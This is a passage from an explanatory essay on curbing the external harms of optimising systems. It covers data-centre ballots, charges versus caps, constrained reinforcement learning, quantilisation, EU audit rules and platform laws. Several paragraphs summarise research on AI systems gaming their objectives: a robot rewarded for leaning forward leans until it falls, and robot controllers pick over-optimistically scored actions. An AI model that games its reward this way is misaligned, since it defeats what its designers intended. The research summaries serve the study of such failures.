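Power usage effectiveness, a common measure of data centre efficiency, divides a site's total electricity use by the amount its computers use, so a lower number is better. Cooling by evaporating water often takes less electricity than mechanical cooling, so an operator can improve the score by using more water, even in a dry region.

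### The November 2026 ballots

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Many of the successful measures were narrower than the bans or halts to construction that Mother Jones describes, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Some applied only to sites above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, and others were temporary, lasting 180 days, for example. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposed a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026).

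The votes are strong evidence that many residents expect to lose from a data centre nearby, but they do not measure the harm. Citizens had proposed more than half of the measures, so the places that voted were probably more hostile than average. A vote gives residents a way to refuse or to demand better terms, which people living on an app's shortcut lack. But it cannot protect people elsewhere, and a company turned away by one town may build in another where residents have less say.

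## Penalties, hard limits and weaker optimisation

The Kansas ban on data centres that use too much water sets a hard limit, which companies may not exceed however much they would profit. A charge for each gallon would let companies decide how much water was worth paying for. An organisation can also restrain itself by adding other people's interests to its objective or by settling for a good result instead of the best one.

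### Adding other terms to the objective

Nokhiz and colleagues write the version with added interests as

$$\min_x \; f(x) + \gamma E^-(x) - \delta E^+(x),$$

where $f$ is the organisation's own cost, $E^-$ and $E^+$ are the harm and benefit to outsiders, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are weights. A regulator can then add taxes, subsidies or constraints. Unless one does, the organisation chooses $\gamma$ itself, and may choose zero.

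Social media companies have the most experience with added terms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* draws on a workshop of 18 people, most of them from seven large platforms. Most platforms already give weight to some measure of quality, for example by demoting clickbait, and the benefits tend to appear slowly. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms. After a month they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. YouTube's watch time fell by 0.5% in the three weeks after it demoted tabloid-style videos, but had more than recovered after three months. Since companies often decide whether to launch a change after a test of one or two weeks, they could easily reject a term that would have helped them.

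Companies can also ask a sample of users whether a post was worth their time and train a model to predict everyone else's answers. When Facebook used such predictions to rank political posts for 15 days in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. But the predictions are rough. At one platform, their correlation with users' actual answers was typically about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match.

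Giving users controls achieves less, because few people use them. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, while 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

Many of these terms benefit both the platform and its users, because better content brings people back. A term that protected only outsiders would not have this effect, and there is little evidence that the existing terms protect outsiders much. Ranking changes typically shift broad outcomes such as polarisation and well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Several of the paper's authors work for platforms, and much of the public evidence comes from leaked documents, so these results may not be typical of what companies have found.

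AI developers can also state such aims in words. In its 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its general-access Claude models, Anthropic warns that products optimised for attention can fail their users' long-term interests. It wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, so that people return because it does them good and not out of compulsion. For example, if a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support too.

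This is a better standard than how often users return, but it is harder to check because a usage log does not record why someone came back. The passage is about the user's interests, so it does not directly address the friend or relative the user is quarrelling with.

### Charges and caps

In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments and shares, in effect capping the weight on sharing at zero for those posts. A regulator could also cap that weight, or charge platforms for it.

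Suppose a platform gives sharing a weight of $\eta$ in its ranking. It gains $10\eta - \eta^2$ in profit, and the resulting hostility costs other people $\eta^2$, both in millions of dollars. The platform picks $\eta = 5$, where its profit peaks at 25. The harm is then also 25, so society gains nothing overall. The best weight for society is $\eta = 2.5$, which maximises profit minus harm, $10\eta - 2\eta^2$. Profit is then 18.75 and harm is 6.25.

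A charge of 5 per unit of $\eta$ leads the platform to choose this value, because it then maximises $10\eta - \eta^2 - 5\eta$. A cap at 2.5 has the same effect. At the cap, slightly more weight on sharing would earn the platform $10 - 2\eta = 5$ per unit, which is the most it would pay to loosen the limit. This amount is the cap's shadow price, and it equals the charge that produces the same result. The platform will prefer the cap, since under the charge it also pays the regulator 12.5. Neither policy by itself compensates the people who bear the remaining 6.25 of harm, though the regulator could pass the revenue from the charge on to them.

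(Unlike the engagement tax, this charge works gradually, because each extra unit of $\eta$ earns the platform less than the one before.)

Charges and caps stop being equivalent when the regulator misjudges the platform's profit. Suppose the profit is actually $14\eta - \eta^2$. The best value of $\eta$ is now 3.5. Under the charge the platform picks 4.5, which is too high, while the cap keeps it at 2.5, which is too low. Either way, society is 2 worse off than at the best value.

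That tie occurs only because, in this example, the harm from each extra unit rises exactly as fast as the profit from it falls. The rows of the table differ in how the harm grows, but in every row an extra unit causes harm of 5 when $\eta = 2.5$, so the regulator would have chosen the same charge and the same cap.

| Harm from each extra unit of η | Best η | Loss under the charge (η = 4.5) | Loss under the cap (η = 2.5) |
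|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | 4.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Rises by 2 per unit, as above | 3.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Rises by 6 per unit | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, derived the general rule. In the terms of this example, the advantage of a charge over a cap is

$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma^2 (s - h)}{2s^2}.$$

Here $s$ is the rate at which the platform's gain from an extra unit falls, $h$ is the rate at which the harm from an extra unit rises, and $\sigma^2$ is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the gain. With $s = 2$ and an error of 4 ($\sigma^2 = 16$), the formula gives 4, 0 and −8 for the three rows. A cap is better when $h$ is greater than $s$, because the amount of harm then matters more than the cost of limiting it.

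Weitzman gives the example of a river that becomes unfit for swimming at a certain level of pollution. Near that level, a little more pollution does a lot of damage, which favours a cap. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that climate change is the opposite case. A few years' emissions add only a little to the carbon dioxide already in the air, so each extra tonne does about the same damage as the last, and research strongly favours a tax. A charge also works better than a cap when there are many polluters with unrelated costs, because those who can cut pollution cheaply will cut the most.

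Uncertainty about the harm favours neither a charge nor a cap, provided it is unrelated to the uncertainty about profit. The choice depends on whether the harm rises steeply, which nobody knows for engagement-based ranking. The small effects on polarisation measured so far show no sign of a threshold, which is a weak reason to prefer a charge. A cap would suit warehouse work better if injuries rise sharply once people move faster than their bodies can recover.

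A regulator who knows how the harm grows can charge the platform for the whole harm, $\eta^2$, instead of choosing between a flat charge and a cap. The platform then maximises $14\eta - 2\eta^2$ and picks $\eta = 3.5$, even if the regulator knows nothing about the platform's profit. In 1974 Weitzman set aside schedules like this as too complicated for practical use. He later noted that a simpler combination, such as a fixed price with a minimum and a maximum quantity, will generally beat either policy alone.

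### Using a price to enforce a limit

Engineers who train AI systems often enforce a cap with an adjustable penalty. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also gives actions a cost and sets a limit on it. The training algorithm multiplies the cost by a number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ when the system exceeds the limit, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

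Suppose the limit in the platform example is 2.5. After each round, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ by however much $\eta$ exceeds 2.5.

| Round | Price λ | Platform's choice of η | Excess over 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.125 | 0.625 |
| 4 | 4.375 | 2.8125 | 0.3125 |

The price approaches the shadow price, 5, and $\eta$ approaches 2.5. If the profit were $14\eta - \eta^2$, the price would approach 9 and $\eta$ would still approach 2.5. The procedure therefore enforces the limit without an estimate of profit, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be.

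A fixed penalty does not guarantee that a limit is kept. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots, points out that a plan that exceeds the safety budget can still score higher than a safe one if its reward is large enough. Similarly, a company could profit from a shortcut that earns more than the resulting fine.

Safe RLHF applies the constrained method to language models. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm from human judgements, then maximises helpfulness subject to a cap on average harm, as *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes. A model can stay within this cap and still seriously injure one person. For example, if the cap is 1, a model that gives 99 harmless answers and one with a harm score of 100 meets it. A later variant constrains the whole distribution of harm, not just its average.

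A charge rewards every reduction in harm, whereas a cap, like Amazon's injury threshold, rewards none below the limit.

### Settling for less than the maximum

Charges and caps work only on harms that somebody has named. Optimising less hard might also reduce harms that nobody has thought of.

In the original example, the platform's maximum profit is 25. If it accepted 90% of that, it could lower $\eta$ from 5 to about 3.4, which would cut the harm by more than half, from 25 to 11.7. The harm falls much more than the profit because profit is almost flat near its peak, so the last increase in the weight on sharing adds very little profit but still adds harm.

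But the platform would also earn 90% of the maximum with $\eta$ at about 6.6, where the harm is 43. Satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough, does not determine which acceptable option to take. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, designed an AI agent that can prefer the more conservative of the acceptable options. Its user specifies a range of acceptable results, such as buying ten apples and oranges for no more than €1 each. At every step, the agent chooses among actions so that the expected total stays within the range, then sets the range to aim for in the next step.

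Dima and colleagues prove that the agent meets its target on average, though not necessarily each time, if the target is feasible and the agent has a correct model of a finite world in which no situation ever recurs. For example, if one action yields 4 and another yields 10, the agent can average 6 by choosing the smaller yield two times out of three, although it will never get 6 on any single try.

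In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Jobst Heitzig, one of the designers, argues more broadly that powerful AI systems should not maximise anything, because nobody can specify human welfare well enough for a system to maximise it safely. A satisficing agent might still do extreme things to make sure of reaching its target, so Heitzig's agents aim for a probability of success well below 100%. A commenter objects that any highly capable agent with the wrong goals is dangerous, whether or not it maximises. Heitzig largely accepts this, and considers giving up maximisation necessary for safety but not sufficient.

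Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a paper for a 2016 conference, expresses how hard a system optimises as a number. MIRI, the AI safety institute where Taylor worked, explains the method in its announcement *New paper* (2015). The designer starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The system ranks these actions by its objective and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$.

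Suppose an editor is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 headlines, one of which is libellous and would cost its victim $100,000. The average cost of the editor's choice is $100. If the libellous headline is also the most clickable, a system that maximises clicks will always choose it, at a cost of $100,000. A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ picks at random from the 100 most clickable headlines, so its average cost is $1,000.

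In general, quantilisation makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the ordinary distribution. If $c$ is a harm that is never negative, it follows that

$$\text{average } c \text{ for the quantiliser} \;\le\; \frac{1}{q} \times \text{average } c \text{ for ordinary actions}.$$

The designer has to know that ordinary actions do little harm on average and decide how much risk to accept, but does not have to know which actions are harmful. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe even if you cannot tell whether any particular apple is good.

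The bound is much less useful for common harms. Suppose a feed picked posts at random from the tenth with the highest predicted engagement. If 1% of all posts were hostile, at most 10% of the posts it showed would be, but if 10% of all posts were hostile, every post it showed could be. Quantilisation therefore protects better against rare disasters than against the frequent, small harms that critics attribute to feeds. Repeated choices weaken this protection further, since with $q = 0.1$ a harm that takes three unusual choices in a row can become 1,000 times as likely.

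In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested the method on three simulated tasks with misleading objectives. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards, so a system trained to maximise the reward leaned until it fell over. The quantilisers, which copied the highest-scoring human demonstrations, beat the maximisers on all three tasks. They substantially beat a system that copied all the demonstrations only on the hopping task with $q = 0.01$, and did somewhat worse than that system on the other two tasks, so most of the benefit seems to have come from copying people.

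Carey also shows that quantilisation has the best guarantee only when the measure overstates how good an action is and never understates it by more than a fixed amount. External costs fit this condition reasonably well, because leaving out a harm makes an action look better than it is.

More recent work on robots also found a modest benefit from weaker optimisation. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a robot controller that chose randomly among 75 candidate actions, with higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen. Some settings raised the rate of safely completed tasks by about 8 or 9 percentage points, from 43.8% without this selection. Favouring high scores too strongly led the controller to pick actions whose scores were too optimistic, while favouring them too weakly lost most of the gain. The survey *Reward Hacking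 in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that weaker optimisation cannot repair an unreliable measure, and that designers need to work on both the measure and how strongly it is optimised.

### Limits in law

Most laws in this area set limits or duties instead of prices. California's warehouse quota law, which took effect in 2022, requires large warehouse employers to give workers their quotas in writing. It also forbids any quota that prevents people from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. New York, Washington, Oregon and Minnesota have passed similar laws. California's law sets no maximum number of items an hour, so it does not directly limit how fast people work between breaks.

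Whether the laws apply also depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses. Amazon disputed the fine and said it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their peers. The complaints that New York was investigating in November 2026 raise the same issue. A rule that disciplines the slowest 5% of workers sets no fixed target, but workers still have to keep up with each other.

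Addictive-feed laws restrict feeds that use data about children to choose which posts to show them. New York's law, passed in 2024, requires a parent's consent before a platform gives such a feed to anyone under 18. Draft rules came out in September 2025, and the law was to take effect 180 days after the attorney general finalised them. California's law, also from 2024, at first covered only users whom a platform knew to be children. From January 2027 it is due to cover every user the platform has not reasonably determined to be an adult. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's law stand but blocked a provision on hiding like counts.

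These laws push platforms towards chronological feeds, at least for children. In the 2020 experiments, a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 20% and on Instagram by 10%. It also raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, probably because the usual feeds ranked posts partly by quality and the chronological ones did not. *Better Feeds* (2025), by KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argues that platforms have options besides today's feeds and chronological ones. It suggests ranking posts by quality, or by appeal across social divides.

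The best defence of the simpler rule is that a regulator can easily check whether a feed is chronological, whereas people can keep arguing about quality. Weitzman made a similar point about open-pit mines, where it is hard to measure how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

The European Union's Digital Services Act takes a broader approach, requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to users' health. In August 2024 TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw from the EU a scheme that gave people points for watching videos. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. TikTok rejected the finding. A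 final decision against a platform can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. This duty can cover new designs that a list of banned features would miss, but it leaves companies less certain of what they have to change.

### Pressure from outside

People who cannot wait for a regulator sometimes try to change a system themselves. In *POTs*, Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) propose "protective optimization technologies", tools that let affected people counter a system's harms without the company's help. They apply the idea to traffic apps and credit scoring. The false traffic reports from residents of streets that Waze used as shortcuts are one example.

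They argue that such tools would be useful even if companies meant well. A company that sincerely tries to maximise social benefit will still cause external costs if it misjudges that benefit, for instance by surveying only its users. In a class of models, the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. In the platform example, missing the best $\eta$ by 0.5 causes a social loss of 0.5, while missing it by 2 causes a loss of 8. Kulynych and colleagues accept that some tools will only shift a harm away from their users, possibly onto people who have no such tool.

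Users of a platform can also act together to improve its recommendations. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) model a recommender that learns too little about a minority's tastes and so shows them whatever the majority likes. If enough majority users deliberately engage with a niche item, the recommender learns the minority's tastes and shows minority users items they prefer. The extra engagement has to be strong enough to change what the recommender learns, but not so strong that it mistakes the majority users for members of the minority. Under these conditions, some users get better recommendations without making anyone else's worse.

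The tactic also benefits a platform that values engagement, because protesters click more than they otherwise would. This gives the platform a reason to tolerate the protest, but also means the protest does nothing to restrain the engagement objective. The protest fills a gap in the recommender's information, and would not help someone harmed by content that other users enjoy.

Fedorova and colleagues tested the idea with data from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They simulated a campaign by 80% of the readers who mostly liked the 30 most popular books. Each participant added a book by one of ten lesser-known authors, along with some of those authors' earlier work. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. Few real campaigns could recruit so many people, but trying to influence other people's feeds seems fairly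 common. In a survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 said they had done so.

### Gaps, gaming and the choice of limits

A limit on one harm can push a company towards another, as when a platform makes up for a limit on sharing by personalising its feed more. Quantilisation is less vulnerable to this because its bound also covers harms that nobody has listed. But the bound is a multiple of the harm that ordinary behaviour does, and ordinary behaviour may already be harmful.

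People also game limits. A rule for data centres above 25 megawatts encourages companies to build sites of 24. On social media, some people report or block posts to reduce their opponents' reach, so some platforms limit how much reports and blocks count. A limit that people can partly evade may still be worth having. A 24-megawatt site uses less power than the 100-megawatt one the company might otherwise have built, although the limit achieves much less if the company builds four of the smaller sites.

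Somebody also has to choose the charge or the cap, and they may know less or have worse motives than the company. Weitzman noted that the choice of policy can affect who decides. If an agency sets charges while the legislature sets caps, the agency can respond faster but may be more likely to give in to special interests.

Leaving the objective alone is equivalent to setting a charge of zero. In the original platform example, the best charge is 5, but any charge between 0 and 10 would be better than none. That wide margin for error depends on the harm being large. If the harm were a tenth as great, the platform would be worth 22.5 to society with no charge and about 18 with a charge of 5.

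## Auditability

A system is auditable if outsiders can check what it optimises and what results. A cap on how much weight a platform gives to sharing is useless if nobody outside the platform can find out the weight.

Auditability differs from transparency, which means that a company discloses information, and from explainability, which means that someone can give an understandable reason for what a system did. Disclosures and reasons can both be wrong. For example, *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research on the reasons TikTok gave users for recommending particular videos. Some of the accounts studied had never left a comment, yet for 34% of the videos they saw, TikTok's explanation was "You commented on similar videos". That explanation is easy to understand, but only someone who knew what the accounts had done could tell that it was false.

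Companies also have to keep the records that an auditor will need. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) discusses a World Economic Forum checklist for governments buying AI, which includes keeping a log from a system's design through to its use. Deciding what to log is hard, because a group that nobody thought about at the start may later complain of unfair treatment. In the library example, the software recorded loans but not the readers who stopped coming, so no later auditor could count them.

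### Four things to check

An auditor can check a system's stated objective, its working code and weights, its outputs, or its effects on people. A system that passes one of these checks may still fail the next.

Facebook's stated objective in 2018 was to promote meaningful interactions between friends. Few auditors would have objected to that, but under the weights Facebook used to rank posts, a furious comment counted as much as a friendly one.

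Acceptable weights can still produce an unwelcome feed. With X's August 2026 weights, the otter photo in the earlier example scored 0.220 and the political jibe 0.195. If the user became a little more argumentative, so that the chance of a reply to the jibe rose from 3% to 4%, the jibe would score 0.245 and rank above the photo without any change to the code.

Harmless outputs can also have harmful effects. An auditor might find only dance videos in a teenager's feed, yet the feed could be keeping her up until two in the morning. Conversely, in the 2020 experiments, Meta's usual ranking changed what people saw, but researchers detected no effect on how they felt about the two parties.

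### What each method can establish

| Method | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Published code | The formula and weights, if the company runs what it published | What people actually see |
| Test accounts | How outputs change when the auditor changes one thing about a user | Effects on real people |
| Browser extensions | What real users see, and how they respond if researchers rearrange it | Phone apps, and people who don't volunteer |
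| Legal access rights | What a company has recorded about the people who ask | People who don't ask, and anything the company never recorded |
| Internal access | What the company's own data, tests and studies contain | Whatever the company withholds |
| Randomised holdout groups | The average effect of a change on users | Effects that appear only when everyone's system changes |

X's published code shows the limits of the first method. Li and Gao could read the scoring formula but had no access to X's full production logs, so they had to rebuild the system and simulate it to find out what different weights would do. They had to use the 2023 version because the tweets they studied dated from that period and X has since replaced its prediction model.

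Solarova and colleagues want auditors to make more use of test accounts. EU law forbids platforms from profiling minors to target advertisements at them. To check compliance, an auditor could open several accounts with a stated age of 15, use some to watch football and others to watch cookery, and see whether the advertisements differ. The results can depend on details such as how long each session lasts, so one run is not enough.

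The audit of Uber by Binns and colleagues shows how much work it takes to audit a company through legal requests for data. People in Britain and the EU have a right to a copy of the data that a company holds about them. The 258 drivers in the audit authorised a non-profit, Worker Info Exchange, to request theirs, and a typical reply contained 40 to 45 files. The files listed what passengers had paid, which the app hides from drivers, but had no trip number to connect a fare with the driver's pay, so the researchers had to match the two by time.

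For about a year from February 2022, the column in Uber's data that had held the passenger's fare seemed to contain something else, so the researchers could not calculate Uber's cut for that period. They checked the column's meaning with drivers and passengers, which an auditor with only the files could not have done. Getting platforms to answer requests for such data often takes complaints to regulators and help from lawyers.

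Internal access can reveal far more, but the company usually sets the terms. The public learned about Amazon's injury studies only through a Senate investigation. The best way to measure effects on people is a randomised holdout group, a random set of users whom a company leaves out of a change so that it can compare them with everyone else, but this method requires many users.

### How many people it takes

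Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a ranking makes people more hostile to the other party. She randomly assigns people to two groups of equal size, gives one group the ranking and surveys both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of $d$ standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}\,(1 - r^2)$$

people. Here $r$ is the correlation between the final survey and one taken before the trial. If there was no earlier survey, $r$ is zero.

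The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found an effect of 0.027 standard deviations, or about $d = 0.03$. An earlier survey makes an effect this small easier to detect because feelings about parties are fairly stable, so the auditor can adjust for existing differences between people. If answers to the two surveys have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance remains after this adjustment.

| Correlation with the earlier survey | People needed per group | Recruits per group if 40% finish |
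|---|---|---|
| No earlier survey | 17,400 | 43,600 |
| 0.5 | 13,100 | 32,700 |
| 0.9 | 3,300 | 8,300 |

The last column uses roughly the completion rate of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. A correlation of 0.9 is also optimistic for anything that changes from day to day, such as mood.

Few outside auditors can afford a trial large enough to detect small effects. A trial with 400 people per group and no baseline survey can reliably detect only effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were 0.03, the trial would have about a 7% chance of a significant result, barely above the 5% chance if the ranking had no effect. A platform that wanted a favourable report could commission such a trial, and the report could truthfully say that independent researchers had found no significant effect. Auditors should therefore state the smallest effect their trial could reliably detect.

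Auditing outputs takes much less data. Milli and colleagues found that tweets in Twitter's engagement feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed. By the same formula, detecting a difference that large takes about 71 independent ratings of each feed.

A platform could easily run the large trial. Two groups of 17,400 people are less than 0.1% of 45 million, the number of monthly users at which the EU's strictest platform rules begin to apply. Platforms already run such tests, including the two-year test in which Facebook gave a random group fewer quality terms. It therefore makes more sense for a regulator to demand the results of these tests, or to require new ones with surveys attached, than to expect academics to recruit 35,000 volunteers.

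### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. This requirement covers 28 services, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Under the Digital Services Act* (2026). ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox were added in August 2026 and have until January 2027 to comply.

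Solarova and colleagues compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, published in late 2024. Large accounting firms carried out the audits under a standard derived from financial auditing, which requires them to confirm that a company's controls exist and work at the time of the check. This suits financial records, which will probably still be correct a week later, but a recommender that keeps learning from new data may behave differently by then.

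The law gives users some control over how a platform recommends content, and auditors tested these controls in very different ways. At YouTube, EY changed the settings and compared the recommendations before and after. In two nearly identical reports on Facebook and Instagram, EY confirmed that the settings were available and easy to find. KPMG said it could not determine whether TikTok's settings had worked properly throughout the period.

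TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted such limits, while the other platforms passed despite similar difficulties. This gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who admit less. On the protection of minors, Meta's auditors accepted the ages users stated, although children who want an account are likely to lie about their age. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and the confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

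By the third round, in 2026, some auditors were declining to judge the most contested questions. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that KPMG gave no verdict on TikTok's protection of minors because regulators were investigating it. Deloitte left seven areas out of its audit of the online shop Shein, including some related to Shein's recommendations. The auditors argued that regulators had evidence that auditors could not see. That may be true, but these omissions leave the public without an independent opinion on the areas that worry regulators most.

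Other auditors were tougher. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its marketplace as very low, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, said the company had not shown that its safeguards worked well enough. Year-to-year comparisons have become harder because Meta and several other companies changed how they score risks.

### Data for researchers

Since 2023, the Act has also required platforms to give independent researchers access to public posts and similar material. Since October 2025, it has let researchers apply through national regulators for internal data, including what individual users saw and the results of platforms' own tests of their algorithms. This data could therefore solve the sample-size problem. A European Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS : l'Europe force l'ouverture des données, leur exploitation reste verrouillée* said that researchers had never had access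 to such data before.

It had not done so by the spring of 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Researchers have also struggled to get public data. X approved only about 5% of their requests, as the German site Netzpolitik reports in *Digital Services Act*. It offered them the equivalent of a service that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, according to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for obstructing researchers, misleading blue check marks and an inadequate archive of advertisements. This was its first fine under the Act. The decision also touched on ranking, because X makes paying subscribers' replies more visible,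 as Fabbri explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026).

In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's promise to provide free access, process applications faster and let eligible researchers collect public posts automatically. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, points out that the only way to test the promise is to apply and see what happens. X had not granted direct access in any of the applications that one group of researchers had tracked. X is also challenging the fine in court, and the United States has said it will join the case on Elon Musk's side, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

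### The Platform Work Directive

In 2024, the EU adopted a separate law, the Platform Work Directive, for people who find work through apps. Companies must tell workers what data their automated systems collect, which factors the systems consider and how those factors affect decisions. Companies may not process data about workers' emotions or private conversations, or collect any data about them while they are off duty. Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that most of these rules also protect the genuinely self-employed.

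A human must make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker, and the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the company must reply within two weeks. If the company has violated her rights, it must correct the violation within two weeks or, if that is impossible, compensate her.

Human review can be cursory, because a person can approve a computer's suggestion in seconds. According to Fabbri, when the European Commission investigated X's blue check marks, it calculated that human reviewers spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds on each account.

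Explanations given to individuals also don't reveal patterns across many decisions. A driver could ask why an app offered her £9 for a trip, but the answer wouldn't reveal that the company takes a larger percentage of expensive fares. Binns and colleagues needed many drivers' records to see that. The directive partly addresses this by requiring companies to evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, together with workers' representatives. Companies must also consult the representatives when they plan to introduce or substantially change such a system, and the representatives may bring in an expert. A company with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs.

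Most workers cannot yet use these rights. A directive binds governments, which must then write it into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had done so by the deadline of December 2, 2026, according to the Hungarian news site 444. The Commission can now take the other governments to court, though this is slow. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with a separate directive on whistle-blowers. The Uber drivers who shared their data will not benefit from the directive because they work in Britain.

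### Objections to audits

An audit can reassure people without checking much. In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, Mökander (2023) warns that a company's claim to have passed an audit may do more harm than good while there is no agreement on what an audit involves. But after a year following an audit of the drug company AstraZeneca, which funded the research, Mökander concluded that well-designed audits help organisations find and reduce some risks. Requiring auditors to state whether they checked the objective, the code, the outputs or the effects would help. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays their fees, though FTI's verdict on AliExpress shows that this does not always happen.

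Companies also object that audits expose trade secrets. This is a fair worry about code, but test accounts and holdout results can show what a system does without revealing how it works. Auditors can inspect the code in confidence, though the public then has to trust their findings. The Commission did not publish its full decision against X. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) reports that the Commission cited companies' commercial interests among its reasons. The public could read the decision only because a US House committee, which regards the Act as censorship, released it in January 2026.

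Privacy is a more serious problem, since a list of the videos someone has watched can reveal their health or politics. The Commission preliminarily found in October 2025 that TikTok and Meta had given researchers inadequate access to public data. TikTok told TechInformed that it had given access to almost 1,000 research teams, and that loosening its safeguards would put the Act in conflict with data protection law. The conflict is real for individual records but much weaker for holdout results, which a platform can share as group averages. In the Uber audit, Worker Info Exchange kept the raw files on a laptop in its own office, and the researchers worked with a version without drivers' names.

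Companies may also game an audit. Shen and colleagues note that someone who knows which measures an auditor monitors can manipulate them, and a platform that recognised test accounts could show them a milder feed. Auditors can make this harder by changing their test accounts without notice and comparing the results with real users' feeds. *From Reports to Reality* (2025) also suggests comparing Instagram's transparency reports, published moderation decisions, risk assessment and audit with one another. A contradiction means that something is wrong, but agreement proves less because most of the information comes from the same company.

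### From a finding to a change

An auditor can find a problem but cannot make the company fix it. FTI Consulting has rated Pornhub as failing to protect minors two years in a row, but it still refuses to check every visitor's age. Amazon's researchers had access to everything they needed, but the company's leaders could still turn down their proposals.

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission stronger powers. It can fine a platform, order it to change its practices or accept binding commitments (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). By early December 2026 it had made 20 preliminary findings against companies but fined only three: X, the online shop Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million), according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. Its case against TikTok's addictive design, for example, had not yet reached a final decision. The Commission tells critics that its decisions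 have to stand up in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake.

These powers get results, but slowly. Users of Facebook and Instagram needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the form for reporting illegal content, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. Meta has made a binding commitment to cut this to two. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and accepted the commitment in November 2026. Meta has four more months to carry it out, so a fairly simple change to a form will have taken almost three years.

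## Reversibility

Getting a company to change a system does not necessarily undo what the system has already done. A change is fully reversible only if people can undo both it and its effects with acceptable effort and expense. Restoring an old setting may take minutes, but the newer one's effects can last much longer.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users to one of the two. The 4,965 people who completed the study spent about seven weeks on their assigned feed. Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the study tested both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table compares people who switched with people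 who stayed on their original feed.

| | Switched on | Switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
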